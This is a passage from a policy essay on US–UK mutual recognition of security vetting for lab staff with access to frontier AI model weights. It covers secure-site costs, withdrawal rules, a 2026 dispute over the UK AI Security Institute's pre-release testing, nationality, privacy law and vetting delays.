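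Companies would probably pay for their own sites, and the bill could be large. In the SL5 draft, the most secure areas have no ordinary windows and need shielding against radio signals and entrances with two sets of interlocking doors. OpenAI or Anthropic could probably afford this. A small British company that tests their models might not, and could lose work as a result.

Withdrawal would also do more damage here than under the other options. If Washington removed a company's London office from the list, everyone there would lose access together, even people whose vetting had raised no concerns. The agreement should set a notice period for ordinary withdrawals and state who must delete or return the weights. The Technology Prosperity Deal's notice period of 180 days would be reasonable for a policy disagreement but far too long after a theft, so each government would also need the power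 to suspend in an emergency and a duty to give reasons when it does.

### The dispute over early testing

A dispute in autumn 2026 showed how quickly political trust can change. On 25 September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. The explanation Stan quoted was "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

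On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

Butcher calls the original instruction an order and says it led Anthropic to restrict access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, but The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes it as a request. Either way, the American government could stop the sharing without a published rule.

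Better vetting would probably not have prevented this. The explanation Stan quoted was about the nationality of the companies, not the reliability of AISI's staff. Those staff work for a close ally's government, and the Technology Prosperity Deal had promised that AISI and its American counterpart would work together to understand the most advanced models. Researchers at a private London office would have less political protection than they do.

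The reversal is more encouraging because it came little more than two weeks after the September reports, apparently without any change to British vetting. But it seems to have depended on a minister's lobbying, and the two governments still disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. A vetting arrangement should therefore have its own rules for withdrawal, so that a dispute about testing or regulation does not automatically end Catrin's access to the model she is working on.

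### Foreign talent and nationality

Strict vetting could drive away researchers the labs need, because those who expect constant suspicion in the US or UK can find work elsewhere, including in China. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. They also report that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

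Khawam and Schnabel propose reserving the demanding checks for a small number of jobs. This should reassure most applicants, but not a Chinese researcher who wants to test whether models can help design weapons. Under the ITAR, the US has a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, and Khawam and Schnabel accept that labs may have to exclude them from such tests altogether. A lab can at least limit the exclusion to those tests and tell applicants about it before they accept a job.

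For other work, the proposal would have officials judge people by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality. This is fairer than a ban by nationality, but it is still harder on some groups. Someone who visits her parents in Shanghai every year has more foreign contacts to explain than someone whose parents live in Cardiff. The lab should ask whether anyone could realistically use those contacts to put pressure on her, and record its reasons. Otherwise, the contacts test could become a nationality test in practice, with the same risk of a discrimination claim.

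### Privacy and employment law

California law makes some background checks difficult to keep confidential. An employer that uses an outside agency to investigate someone's character or way of life must explain the nature and scope of the inquiry to that person in writing and get their written permission. The person can then ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told US senators that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

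Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive material and give the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. Both ideas would protect intelligence sources, but an employee might lose a job without learning why. An independent reviewer who could read the full file would reduce that risk. Britain's Security Vetting Appeals Panel could serve as a model.

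Employees in the British office may not feel free to refuse their employer's request, so their consent is often a weak legal basis for handling their data. The lab would need another legal basis for intrusive checks, and it should collect no more than the job requires. It could then send the California office only Catrin's vetting level, the date of the check and any restriction on her access, because her manager there does not need her answers about her debts or family.

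### Mistakes and delays

If two countries rely on one check, a mistake in that check affects both. For example, if British officials miss a job applicant's links to a foreign intelligence service, the lab might give that person access in both London and California. Separate American vetting might have caught the links.

Repeating the whole investigation would remove most of the benefit of recognition. As a safeguard, the receiving government could search only its own records for the person's name. Each government should also have to report new concerns about anyone it has vetted, as the Dutch–American arrangement requires, and explain any change in its standards. The SL5 rule that two people must approve critical operations would limit the damage from a mistake that both governments missed.

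A new scheme could also lengthen the queue for everyone else who needs vetting. Developed Vetting (DV) in Britain already takes months. If a London office with 800 staff sent them all for intensive vetting, it would add considerably to officials' work. If it sent only those with access to the model weights, and they made up 5% of staff, officials would have 40 people to vet.

New recruits should be able to start some work while they wait for vetting to finish. The SL5 draft allows provisional access during this period if the lab adds other controls. Catrin could begin by testing an unreleased model through a monitored connection, without ever receiving a copy of the weights, and the lab could widen her access once the checks were complete.
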